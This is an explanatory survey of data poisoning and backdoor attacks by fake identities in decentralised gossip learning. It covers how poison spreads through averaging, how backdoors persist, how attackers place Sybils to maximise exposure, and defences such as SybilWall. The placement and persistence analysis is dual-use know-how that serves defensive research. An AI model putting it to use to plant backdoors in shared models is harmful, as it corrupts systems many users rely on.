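# Sybil poisoning in decentralised gossip learning, and defences that limit hops and connections

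## Gossip learning, poisoned models and fake identities

Gossip learning trains a machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. It trains its copy, exchanges models with a few other nodes (its neighbours), averages the models it receives with its own, and repeats the process. The raw data stay on their nodes, and after enough rounds the copies should come close to a single model that draws on everybody's data. Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011) proposed the method in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* for peer-to-peer networks in which every node holds one private record, such as a user profile or a sensor reading from a phone. They had spam filters and recommendations in mind. A current use is medical imaging. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging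 for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) describes training tissue-image classifiers on six nodes, linked in a ring or in a slightly denser random network.

Averaging makes gossip learning vulnerable to poisoning because a node cannot inspect the data behind the models it receives. An attacker can train a model to make a chosen mistake and send it to its neighbours, which average it into their own models and pass the result on. Where anyone may join the network, the attacker can also join many times under fake identities that look unrelated, usually called Sybils. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes SybilWall, a defence against poisoning by Sybils in which nodes forward models over a few links of the network, compare them, and give little weight to neighbours whose models look suspiciously alike.

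### The training round

Federated learning, the better-known arrangement, does have a server. The server sends the current model to all participants, they train it on their own data and send the results back, and the server averages them. The standard rule weights each participant by how much data it has:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, w_i^t$$

Here $w_i^t$ is participant $i$'s trained model in round $t$, $|D_i|$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $|D|$ is the total over all participants. The server is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. It is also a good place for a defence, because every model arrives at one machine in the same round and the operator can search them all for outliers. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gossip node receives updates only from a small,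 changing set of other nodes and has to judge them on its own.

In gossip learning every node does the server's job for its own neighbourhood. In the version that Werthenbach and Pouwelse use, each node first trains its model on its own data for a fixed number of passes (ten in their experiments) and sends the result to all its neighbours. It waits for their models to arrive. Then it averages them with its own, and the average is the starting point for the next round. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *GRANITE*, write the averaging step as

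$$\theta_i \leftarrow W_{ii}\,\theta_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} W_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

where $\theta_i$ is node $i$'s model (a long list of numbers), $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to the model from node $j$. The weights in each row add up to one, and the whole table $W$ is the mixing matrix. The number of a node's neighbours is its degree. Under plain averaging, a node of degree $d$ gives each of the $d+1$ models, its own included, the weight $1/(d+1)$.

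This version is synchronous, so no node starts the next round until the models for the current one have arrived. Phones and home computers don't run on a shared schedule, and the asynchronous version drops the rounds. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Each node wakes up at its own time, picks one neighbour at random and sends it the current model. The receiving node averages the incoming model with its own, giving each equal weight, and then trains on its own data. The paper also describes a compromise, in which a node stores the models it receives until it next wakes, merges them all at once, trains, and sends the result to all its neighbours. In many asynchronous systems the neighbours also change over time, because a background service keeps supplying new addresses.

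Gregoriadis and colleagues use "gossip learning" only for asynchronous methods, while *FedBGS* (2026) also includes synchronous ones. The broader definition is more useful for studying poisoning, because a poisoned model enters through averaging in both kinds. SybilWall is synchronous, so only the broader definition covers it.

In practice, different nodes hold different kinds of data, which makes poisoned models harder to detect. One phone may hold mostly pictures of cats, another mostly pictures of food. Statisticians call such data non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed). Experimenters imitate this unevenness by using a Dirichlet distribution to divide each class of examples randomly among the nodes, with one number setting how uneven the division is. Mathieu, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Stream Learning*, use 100 for a nearly even split and 0.1 for a very lopsided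 one, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse use 0.1 as their default. Honest models trained on such data differ a good deal from one another, so an unusual model may come from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data, such as a phone holding mostly pictures of birds.

### Label flipping and backdoors

The crudest poisoning attacks ruin the whole model. Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated a decentralised search engine in which 20 of 100 nodes sent malicious updates. One standard attack reduced ranking quality at honest nodes from 0.42 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Users would notice a drop that large. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker wants to cause one particular error while everything else keeps working.

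In label flipping, the attacker swaps labels in its own training data and then trains as usual. For example, if the model is meant to recognise handwritten digits, the attacker relabels its pictures of 1 as 7. In the version Werthenbach and Pouwelse test, it also relabels its 7s as 1s. A model trained on this data confuses those two digits but classifies the other eight as well as before.

A backdoor needs a hidden pattern, called the trigger. The attacker might put a small square in the top left corner of its training pictures and label all the marked ones 0. The resulting model classifies an ordinary 4 as a 4, but a 4 with the square as a 0. Honest users are unlikely to find this by testing, because their test pictures don't have the square. For either attack, the attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. For the backdoor, this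 is the share of marked digits other than 0 that the model classifies as 0.

### One attacker, many names

The term "Sybil" in this sense dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. A remote party on a network is known only by its messages, and its identity is typically a cryptographic key, which anyone can generate in any quantity. The paper shows that without a central authority to certify one identity per party, a single party can always present several, except under conditions that no large network meets. Even if every newcomer must solve a puzzle that takes computing time, a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the checks do not all take place at once, it can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers also fails once enough members are fake, because the fake members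 can vouch for any number of others.

A network could still admit people by invitation only. Werthenbach and Pouwelse object that such hurdles slow adoption, which matters more when training is meant to run unnoticed in the background on people's devices. Large open training runs now exist. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run, open to anyone, in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a language model of 8.6 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run for a model of 72 billion parameters. Neither run is gossip learning, and the second has a validator, which gossip learning lacks, that scores participants' updates and selects which ones enter the average.

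Without a validator, an attacker's influence on a node depends on how many of its neighbours the attacker controls. Suppose a node averages its own model with those of five neighbours, weighting all six equally. One Sybil among the neighbours supplies 1/6 of the average, or about 17%, and two supply a third. Three supply half, leaving a third for the two honest neighbours and 1/6 for the node's own model. In a federated system with 99 honest participants and equal amounts of data, the same three Sybils would supply 3/102 of the average, or about 3%. The attacker needs several identities because a node links to each identity only once. In asynchronous gossip learning, a single poisoned message immediately gets half the weight, although the next honest message halves it again.

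A sixth of the participants can be enough to poison a model. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit reader in a federated system with ten honest clients, each holding pictures of only one digit, and then added Sybils whose 1s were labelled 7. With one Sybil, the final model read 35.9% of the 1s as 7s. With two, it misread 96.2% of them this way, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Those two Sybils were a sixth of the twelve clients, the same share as one Sybil in the six-model average. The attack worked because only one honest client had any 1s to train on, and the Sybils outnumbered it two to one. So with non-i.i.d. data, an attacker has to outweigh only the honest nodes that hold examples of the target class, and there may be none among five neighbours.

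Fake identities that give an attacker extra places among a node's neighbours can also defeat the simplest checks. In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025), each node compares every model it receives with the median of all the models its neighbours sent, and marks down those that lie far from it. This works against one bad neighbour, but if three neighbours out of five send the same poisoned model, that model becomes the median and the two honest models are marked down. To counter this, Bouhaddi and Adi add an alarm for neighbours whose models are too similar, but it goes off only if the node's own error is also high. A backdoor that leaves performance on ordinary data intact would probably not trigger it.

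Belal and colleagues describe Sybil attackers that flood the address service with their own identifiers until they appear far too often among honest nodes' neighbours. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier work showing that Sybil attacks are feasible against video streaming, file systems and reputation systems.

### What the attacker can do

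Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume an attacker that can create any number of Sybils and connect them to any honest nodes it chooses. A link between a Sybil and an honest node is called an attack edge. The attacker cannot access honest nodes' data or tamper with their models directly. It can only take part in the ordinary exchange, using models that it has trained on flipped labels or marked pictures.

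Every message carries a digital signature, so the attacker cannot send a model in somebody else's name. But although a signature proves that two messages come from the holder of the same key, it does not show whether two different keys belong to different people.

The remaining assumptions favour the defender. Each node sends the same model to all its neighbours in a given round, each node's degree is capped, and every honest node has at least one honest neighbour, which rules out an attacker who surrounds a node completely. Extra Sybils also bring no extra computing power, so the attacker cannot train a separate model for each of them. This last assumption matters because it is the reason to expect Sybils' models to look alike. It is least convincing for small models, because training many of them takes little computing power. Syros and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, which can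 change the training procedure itself, magnify its updates and, in the strongest case, see every connection in the network.

### An early test of the attack

Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, measured the effect of a backdoor in simulated gossip networks of 100 and 150 nodes, with up to 30% of the nodes malicious. Each node trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 250 images of handwritten digits. The malicious nodes put a nine-pixel mark on a fifth of their images, relabelled those as 0, and otherwise followed the protocol. Under that protocol, each node sends one slice of its model at a time to a random neighbour, and counters regulate how often it sends.

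With malicious nodes in random positions, the backdoor worked on about 10 to 20% of marked pictures in most settings, 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Cutting the model into more slices weakened the backdoor. Pham and colleagues suggest that this spreads the parameters that respond to the mark over many slices, so honest nodes are less likely to take them in. When nodes sent the model whole or in four slices, the attack was much stronger, but accuracy on clean pictures also fell. Letting nodes drop in and out, so that each was online only a fifth of the time, weakened the attack when nodes sent the model whole but otherwise made little difference.

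The attack's success rate was only 10 to 20%, even though nearly a third of the network was malicious, but the conditions favoured the defenders. The data were i.i.d., so every honest node had roughly 25 correct examples of each digit with which to correct its model after every merge. The malicious nodes were also ordinary members of the network rather than Sybils, so their number was limited and the network determined their links.

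Pham and colleagues also built networks in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few (their degrees follow a Zipf law). Making the best-connected nodes malicious instead of a random selection, with nothing else changed, raised backdoor success by 48 percentage points on average. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 38 points, a loss large enough to reveal the attack.

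## How a poisoned model spreads through repeated averaging

A gossip node can pick up a backdoor from honest neighbours without connecting to the attacker. When an honest node averages a poisoned model into its own, the result contains some of the poison. The node trains that result on clean data and sends it to all its neighbours, which repeat the process. Every message after the attacker's carries a valid signature from an honest node that has followed the protocol.

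Suppose the attacker is next to node A on a long line, with B beyond A and C beyond B. Each honest node averages its own model with its two neighbours' models, giving each a weight of one third. Let the strength of the backdoor be 1 in the attacker's model and 0 in a clean one. This example leaves out training. After one round, A is at 1/3. After two rounds, A is at 4/9 and B at 1/9. After three, A is at 0.52, B at 0.19 and C, three hops from the attacker, at 0.04. The poison advances one hop per round, and it keeps getting stronger at the nodes it has already reached because the attacker sends the poisoned model again every round.

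### Averaging alone never removes the poison

The mixing matrix $W$, whose entries $W_{ij}$ are the weights for one round of averaging, allows this calculation for any network. The entry $(W^t)_{ij}$ of its $t$-th power is the share of node $j$'s starting model that node $i$ holds after $t$ rounds of pure averaging. This share can be large even if the two nodes have no direct link, as long as paths of $t$ steps or fewer connect them.

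Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, fill in the matrix with a common rule:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}$$

for linked nodes of degree $d_i$ and $d_j$, with the rest of the weight going to the node's own model. On a ring, where everybody has two neighbours, this gives one third each. Under this rule the columns of the matrix add up to one as well as the rows, so averaging moves strength around without changing the total. If an attacker sent one poisoned model into a connected network of 50 nodes and then left, pure averaging would eventually leave every node with 1/50 of it. If the attacker stayed, ignored everyone else's models and kept sending its own, every honest node would end up at full strength.

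A server-based system is the extreme case because the server sends its average to every node. If the server fails to filter out a poisoned model, that model reaches the whole network in one round.

### The diffusion model

In practice nodes also train between averages, and training on clean data can wear a backdoor down. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, combine the two effects in a model that they borrow from the study of epidemics. Honest nodes correspond to people who can catch a disease, poisoned updates to the infection, and local training to recovery. Their equation is

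$$s(t+1) = (I - M)\,W\,s(t) + u$$

Here $s(t)$ lists the strength of the backdoor in each node's model in round $t$, and multiplying it by $W$ does the averaging. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ has each node's training decay $\mu$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so training leaves an honest node with a fraction $1-\mu$ of its backdoor strength after averaging. Attackers have a training decay of zero. The last term, $u$, is the strength that attackers add in each round, and is zero for honest nodes. For example, if a clean node on a ring has neighbours at 0.6 and 0.3, averaging raises its strength from 0 to 0.3, and training with $\mu = 0.3$ then reduces it to 0.21.

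If the attack goes on long enough, the strengths level off. Pan and Tang prove this for any connected network in which at least one honest node has a positive training decay. Writing $A$ for $(I-M)W$, the final strengths are

$$s^* = u + Au + A^2u + A^3u + \dots$$

The first term is the poison that attackers add in the current round. The second is the poison they added one round earlier, after one round of averaging and training, and each later term goes back one more round. Older poison contributes less because it has been through more rounds of training.

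They also give an upper bound on the strength at an honest node $d$ hops from an attacker that adds $u_a$ per round:

$$s_i(t) \le u_a\,(1-\mu)^{d} \sum_{k=0}^{t-d} (1-\mu)^k$$

The factor $(1-\mu)^d$ removes a share $\mu$ for each hop, and the sum adds the contributions of successive rounds. The sum is empty until the poison has had time to travel $d$ hops, and it approaches $1/\mu$ in the long run.

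This bound is loose because the proof replaces every mixing weight with 1. This ignores the dilution from averaging, so at $\mu = 0.3$ the bound shrinks by only 30% per hop. The proof also applies the decay factor to the attacker, although attackers have no decay in the model. For an attacker that mostly ignores incoming models and keeps adding to its own, the true strength can exceed the bound. Solving the equation itself is safer and takes only a few lines for a ring.

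### A backdoor on a long ring

Take a ring long enough that the far side doesn't matter, with weights of one third and one attacker whose strength stays at 1. This is an attacker that ignores incoming models and sends out a fully backdoored one in every round. Once the strengths have levelled off, the node at distance $d$ satisfies

$$s_d = \frac{1-\mu}{3}\,\left(s_{d-1} + s_d + s_{d+1}\right)$$

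Suppose that strength changes by a constant factor $r$ per hop, so that $s_d = r^d$. Putting this in and dividing by $r^d$ gives

$$r + \frac{1}{r} + 1 = \frac{3}{1-\mu}$$

For any positive $\mu$ this has one solution below 1 and one above it. The larger one would have the poison growing with distance, so the smaller one applies. It gives these strengths:

| Training decay μ | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
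|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a training decay of 0.3, the backdoor is nearly gone after three hops. With a decay of 0.01, a node ten hops away still carries more of the backdoor than a node two hops away does at 0.3. With no training decay, the factor is 1 and the backdoor does not fade. Distance therefore protects a node only to the extent that the honest nodes in between weaken the backdoor.

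Distance still delays the poison. With $\mu = 0$, it spreads along the ring like heat along a metal bar, so the time it takes to reach a node grows with the square of the distance. A node five hops away reaches half strength after about 80 rounds, and a node ten hops away after about 330. After 30 rounds, the poison's strength is about 0.26 at the nearer node and 0.03 at the farther one. A short experiment on a ring would therefore show the backdoor fading with distance even if training removed none of it.

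### When honest training removes a backdoor

The outcome now depends on the size of $\mu$. Training changes a model where it gets the node's own data wrong, so the size of $\mu$ depends on whether honest data contradict what the attacker trained the model to do.

If the attacker has used label flipping to teach the model to read 1 as 7, training on pictures of 1s corrects the error, so a node without any has a training decay close to zero for this attack. In the federated test by Fung and colleagues, only one of ten honest clients held any 1s. With non-i.i.d. data like this, the diagonal of $M$ would be mostly zeros, and nodes without 1s would pass the poison on almost intact. Along a stretch of ring without the target class, the steady strength at each node is the mean of its two neighbours' strengths, so it declines in a straight line towards the next node that can correct the error. This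 is much slower than declining by a constant factor per hop.

A backdoor with a hidden trigger is harder to unlearn, because honest nodes' pictures do not contain the trigger. In a linear classifier, for example, the training correction to a pixel's weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness. If the trigger is a white square in a corner that is black in every honest node's pictures, honest training does not change the weights under it, unless the training method also shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In a deep network, most weights serve several purposes, so training for the main task disturbs the backdoor by accident. Pan and Tang rely on this when they assume that the backdoor fades at a constant rate, which they call a first-order approximation to a complicated process.

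Attackers can try to limit the damage that honest training accidentally does to a backdoor. Neurotoxin, for example, puts the backdoor in the parameters that honest training changes least. Other evidence comes from federated learning, where researchers often stop the attack and measure how well the backdoor survives training by honest clients. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), backdoors that relabelled ordinary examples weakened more between attacks than backdoors built on rare or unrelated images, which conflicted less with honest updates. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a run in which the attackers left after 400 rounds. Neurotoxin and the older fixed-mark backdoor then declined gradually, while a backdoor with a trigger optimised to avoid interfering with the main task held steady for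 over 1,000 rounds. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack. Its method makes the network's inner layers represent marked pictures much like genuine members of the target class, so honest training is unlikely to separate them again.

Even when a backdoor fades, it may not fade at a constant rate. After the attacks in *STAIN-FL* (2026) ended, the backdoor's success rate was above 50% for 1 to 10 rounds, above 40% for 13 to 27, and above 30% for 110 to 170, depending on the settings. With a constant $\mu$, the fall from 40% to 30% should take about 1.3 times as long as the fall from 50% to 40%, but it took at least five times as long. Estimating $\mu$ from the first few rounds after an attack would therefore badly understate how long the remaining backdoor effect lasts.

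A server also averages in honest updates from clients across the whole system, while a gossip node averages only with its neighbours, which may carry the same backdoor. These lifetimes therefore do not apply directly to gossip learning, but backdoors persist in both settings for the same reason, which is that honest data give training no errors to correct.

### Measured spread in gossip networks

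*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the defence ARGUS, tested a backdoor attack on gossip learning with 16 nodes, each linked to three neighbours. The nodes trained on photographs in ten classes, divided unevenly among them. One malicious node added a small square to 30% of its training pictures, relabelled them, and ignored all incoming models. With no defence, the backdoor worked on over 80% of marked pictures at the attacker's direct neighbours. It reached the other nodes later but still worked on about 60% of marked pictures there, and the average across all honest nodes was above 60%.

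In a second run, the attacker stopped at round 100. The success rate dropped by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds of honest training, and it rebounded quickly when the attacker resumed. If the success rate was near 60% when the attacker stopped, and if it is proportional to strength, then strength halved in 80 rounds, which implies a $\mu$ slightly below 0.01. At $\mu = 0.3$, strength would have halved in two rounds.

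The spread in the first run also suggests that honest training removed very little of this backdoor. An idealised version of that network has three nodes one hop from the attacker, six at two hops and six at three. For $\mu = 0.3$, the diffusion model gives the direct neighbours a strength of 0.24 and the other nodes less than 0.07. For $\mu$ between 0.01 and 0.02, it gives the neighbours 0.74 to 0.84 and the other nodes 0.61 to 0.78, which is far closer to what Biswas and colleagues measured. Both estimates are rough, because success need not be proportional to strength.

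A low training decay also explains why partial filtering helped so little. When honest nodes rejected half of the malicious updates, average attack success still reached 55%, and when they rejected three quarters it reached 34%. If the poison barely fades between malicious updates, it can build up to nearly the same level even when fewer of them get through.

Pan and Tang tested their equation on 20 nodes over 15 rounds. They ranked the nodes by the strength it predicts, using $\mu = 0.3$, and compared this with the ranking by actual attack success. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 for a model that classifies sentences from medical abstracts and 0.68 for one that recognises traffic signs. Leaving ties aside, the equation ordered about 75% and 84% of node pairs correctly, which is decent for an equation that uses only the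 network and the attackers' positions.

The rankings support the idea that the pattern of links, through $W$, largely determines which nodes get the most poison, but they are not evidence for a training decay of 0.3. With one attacker on a ring, every value of $\mu$ ranks the nodes identically, by distance. Gabrielli and Tolomei use a model with no training decay. They add up the entries of $W, W^2, W^3$ and so on, from attackers to honest nodes, for as many rounds as training lasts, and this sum also predicts well which sets of attackers do the most harm. Two models with very different assumptions about what training removes can therefore both get the order right.

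The damage done by a given strength of poisoning varies with the type of model. In Pan and Tang's tests, attackers could magnify their updates before sending them. The attack's success rose smoothly with magnification for the sentence classifier, but jumped to a high level after a small increase for the traffic-sign model. With a model of the second kind, a node several hops from the attackers may be safe at one strength and almost fully compromised at a slightly higher one.

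Some experiments show a backdoor dying out with distance. Gabrielli and Tolomei trained one node of a ring on pictures with a white square in the corner, and the backdoor survived for only some hops on either side. Possible reasons are training decay, a sharp threshold for success, and too little time, since most of their experiments lasted only 30 rounds and a ring is the slowest of networks. But in their 50-node networks of other shapes, with five malicious nodes, honest nodes inherited the backdoor and passed it on. It reached honest nodes with no malicious neighbour, and after several rounds it worked there at substantial rates.

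Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, saw the same weakening when honest data did not directly contradict the attacker. Their attacker trained its model to label a picture of a shark as a ship, in a task whose ten classes do not include sharks. The farther a node was from the attacker, the less often its model called the shark a ship compared with the attacker's model. The researchers attribute this to honest updates partly cancelling the attacker's along the way.

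Unusual data spreads in the same way even without an attacker. In *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025) placed unusual data on a single node of an otherwise uniform network. After 40 rounds, mainly the nodes close to it had learned that data well. This knowledge spread less far when the starting node had fewer links, and it had trouble crossing between tightly knit groups. The researchers made it spread farther by giving more weight to well-connected neighbours, but they warn that this would help malicious data just as much.

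The shape of the network also affects recovery. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, ran the Neurotoxin attack on models that recognise human activities from phone sensors, with 15% of the nodes malicious for 25 rounds. Without a defence, the attack's peak success rate ranged from 65.3% in a 50-node network with ten neighbours per node to 97.8% on a ring. These figures are for the worst-hit honest node, so they are a poor measure of how far the poison spread. Each node gave its own model half the weight in its average, so a node between two attackers on a ring took the other half from them, regardless of the rest of the network. After the attack ended, with a defence that only limits the size of each update, success on the ring fell below half within 24 rounds, but on networks with many shortcuts it stayed above half for the rest of the run, at least 50 rounds. A plausible reason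 is that on a ring the poison stays local and the clean models beyond it dilute it, while shortcuts carry it to every node and leave few clean models to dilute it.

### Influence hops and evidence hops

Nodes in a defended gossip network share models for two purposes, averaging and comparison, and it helps to count the hops for each separately. Influence hops are the steps by which poison spreads through averaging. Evidence hops are the steps over which nodes forward a model, or something they have learned from it, only so that others can compare it, never average it. In ARGUS, for example, the neighbours of a suspect node compare their findings, so evidence travels at most two hops. In SybilWall, evidence can travel a few hops.

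A designer can cap evidence hops by limiting how many hops nodes forward a model. The cap does not limit influence hops, because the poison spreads through the ordinary models that honest nodes publish every round rather than through forwarded copies. On the ring with $\mu = 0.01$, a forwarding limit of two hops would keep the attacker's own model from reaching a node five hops away, but that node's model would still carry the backdoor at a strength of 0.42.

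More evidence would not help that node much either, because its neighbours are honest and the models they send are their own work. It also cannot easily spot the poison by looking for outliers, since its own model and those around it have all absorbed some of the same poison. Bouchiha and colleagues moved defences from a server to individual nodes in a gossip network. One defence, which compares models for similarity, had held the attack's success rate to about 20% or less on the server but let it reach nearly 100% in the gossip network. They attribute the failure partly to each node's narrow view and partly to the poison in the model that the node uses as its standard.

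A Sybil's poisoned model enters the honest part of the network through an attack edge, which is a link between a Sybil and an honest node. Only the honest node on that link can give the model a weight of zero before anyone has averaged it in. To recognise the Sybil by its resemblance to other Sybils, that node needs to see their models too. If the attacker has connected those Sybils to other honest nodes, their models have to be forwarded from there, and they arrive only if the cap on forwarding allows enough hops.

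## Where an attacker attaches its fake identities

An attacker with a limited number of attack edges can spread them across the network or concentrate them on a few honest nodes. Spreading them brings the poison close to more nodes and makes a node that receives one Sybil's model less likely to have a second one to compare it with. Concentrating them gives the attacker a larger share of each chosen node's average, but each of those nodes then receives several near-identical models that it can compare.

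With plain averaging, an attacker gains more influence by attaching its Sybils to different nodes than to the same one, even if nobody is looking for Sybils. If an honest node has four honest neighbours, a Sybil that joins it supplies 1/6 of its average, since the node averages six models including its own. Three Sybils on three such nodes have a combined weight of 1/2 per round. On the same node they have only 3/8, because each extra Sybil dilutes the other Sybils' models as well as the honest ones.

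Concentrating Sybils around a few nodes helps the attacker when it has to cross a threshold. A node that takes the median of its neighbours' models can withstand one Sybil among five neighbours but not three. Likewise, if a backdoor works only above a certain strength, an attacker may do better to poison a few nodes heavily than many lightly.

Uneven placement can make an attack much less effective. Liu and colleagues split a backdoor trigger into pieces and had each malicious node train on one piece. The attack's success rate fell sharply when the malicious nodes were unevenly distributed over the network. Splitting the trigger probably made the drop larger, since an honest node far from some of the attackers would pick up only part of the pattern.

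### The Spread Sybil Poisoning attack

To test SybilWall, Werthenbach and Pouwelse defined the Spread Sybil Poisoning attack. The attacker places its attack edges far apart to avoid detection, while keeping every honest node close to at least one of them to maximise its influence. The second aim resembles siting a fixed number of fire stations to cover as many homes as possible, which is NP-hard. They therefore approximate the best solution with K-medoids, a clustering method that divides the network into groups of nearby nodes and picks the most central node in each group.

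The size of the attack depends on the attack edge density φ, the average number of attack edges per honest node. A network with $|N|$ honest nodes gets $\lceil |N|\,\varphi \rceil$ attack edges, spread so that the counts for any two honest nodes differ by at most one. At φ = 1.5, about half of the honest nodes have one attack edge and the rest have two. The attacker divides the edges among its Sybils, each limited by the cap on connections. SybilWall's default setting has 99 honest nodes and at most eight neighbours per node, so φ = 1 requires 99 attack edges and at least 13 Sybils, while φ = 0.1 requires ten edges and two Sybils.

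Werthenbach and Pouwelse distinguish three cases by density. In the dense case, φ is at least 2, and every honest node has two or more Sybils among its neighbours. This gives the attacker a lot of influence. For example, a node with eight neighbours, four of them Sybils, gets 4/9 of its average from the attacker. But each node receives at least two suspiciously similar models every round, which it can compare on its own.

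The distributed case covers densities between a threshold ε and 2. At least one honest node then has fewer than two attack edges, so it has at most one Sybil neighbour and no second one whose model it could compare. At φ = 1, every honest node is in this position. Each one averages in a poisoned model every round, and can recognise it as a Sybil's only if a similar model arrives from elsewhere in the network. That model must come from a different Sybil, because two honest nodes linked to the same Sybil receive the same model under the same name, as they would from a shared honest neighbour.

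In the sparse case, φ is at most ε, and most honest nodes have no Sybil neighbour. At φ = 0.1, about one in ten has one. The poison reaches the others only through honest nodes, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse rely on it fading along the way. How much it fades depends on how much of it honest training removes. The few nodes with a Sybil neighbour are the hardest to help, because the next Sybil is likely to be far away.

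ε has no stated value, so it is unclear whether a test at φ = 0.3, say, belongs to the distributed or the sparse case. No single value would suit every network, because the distance from honest nodes to the nearest attack edge can vary widely at the same density. At φ = 0.1 on a ring, the attack edges are about ten hops apart, and some honest nodes are five hops from the nearest attacked node. If every node instead has eight honest neighbours, each attack edge can have nine honest nodes within a hop, including the attacked node, so ten well-placed edges could cover up to 90 of the 99 honest nodes. A more useful threshold might be the density below which a second Sybil is usually too far away for its model to arrive by forwarding.

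Werthenbach and Pouwelse call the attack a worst case for defences that compare models. They expected distant attack edges to be harder to detect, but they used the same placement strategy throughout and did not test it against others. Many of their experiments also left the attacker little choice of placement. K-medoids decides which nodes get an extra edge only when φ is not a whole number. At φ = 1, their default, every honest node gets exactly one attack edge, so the attacker can choose only which of these edges belong to the same Sybil.

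### Measuring exposure

Trying out every placement by training a model is impractical. There are more than two million ways to choose five malicious nodes out of 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei instead score a placement using only the mixing matrix $W$. Their measure, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence, is the average exposure of honest nodes to malicious ones over $T$ rounds:

$$E_T = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} \left(W + W^2 + \dots + W^T\right)_{ik}$$

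where $H$ is the set of honest nodes and $B$ the set of malicious ones.

The higher powers of $W$ account for nodes beyond the attacker's immediate neighbours. An entry of $W^2$, for example, covers two-step routes:

$$(W^2)_{ik} = \sum_j W_{ij} W_{jk}$$

This multiplies the weight that $i$ gives to $j$ by the weight that $j$ gives to $k$, and sums the results over every intermediate node $j$. Two nodes with several neighbours in common therefore get a larger entry than two with only one. $W^3$ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. A route can stay at the same node for a step, because each node also gives some weight to its own model.

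On a long ring with weights of one third and a single attacker, the attacker's direct neighbour has an exposure of 1/3 + 2/9 + 6/27 = 0.78 over three rounds. A node two hops away has 0 + 1/9 + 3/27 = 0.22, and one three hops away has 1/27, or 0.04. Counting only direct links to the attacker would give the two more distant nodes a score of zero.

The score can also be written in a way that shows what makes a placement good for the attacker. The columns of this $W$ add up to one, so each malicious node hands out one unit of influence for every power of $W$ in the sum. Whatever does not go to honest nodes goes to malicious ones. With $m$ malicious nodes, this means that

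$$|H|\,E_T = mT - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j,k \in B} (W^t)_{jk}$$

The last term is the influence that the attacker wastes on its own nodes. Some of it returns to the node it came from, and some reaches other malicious nodes.

An attacker does best with malicious nodes that are both well connected and far apart, because well-connected nodes waste little influence on themselves and distant ones waste little on each other. Under the weighting rule that Gabrielli and Tolomei use, a hub with 19 less-connected neighbours gives its own model a weight of only 1/20, while a node whose only link is to that hub gives its own model 19/20. A rule that considers only connections or only distance can pick nodes that are very poor by the other measure. In a fully connected network with equal weights, every placement scores the same.

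### How much placement matters

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the measure over 30 rounds on networks of 50 nodes, five of them malicious. They used six network shapes with similar average degrees, between about four and five, so that differences in the number of links would not explain the results. The ring of cliques and the dragonfly network both have ten tightly knit groups of five nodes. Each group links to the next group on either side in the ring, and to four other groups in the dragonfly. Scale-free networks have a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes. Community networks have five loose groups of ten nodes, and core-periphery networks have a well-connected core of ten nodes surrounded by 40 others. In geometric networks, nodes have random positions on a square and link to those nearby.

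Gabrielli and Tolomei compared several rules for choosing the malicious nodes, including one for spreading them out, proposed in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025). The malicious nodes put a white square on a fifth of their digit images and relabelled those images as 0. The data were i.i.d., and honest nodes used no defence. The table gives the average backdoor success rate at honest nodes.

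| Network | Random | Most links | Spread out | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Communities | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
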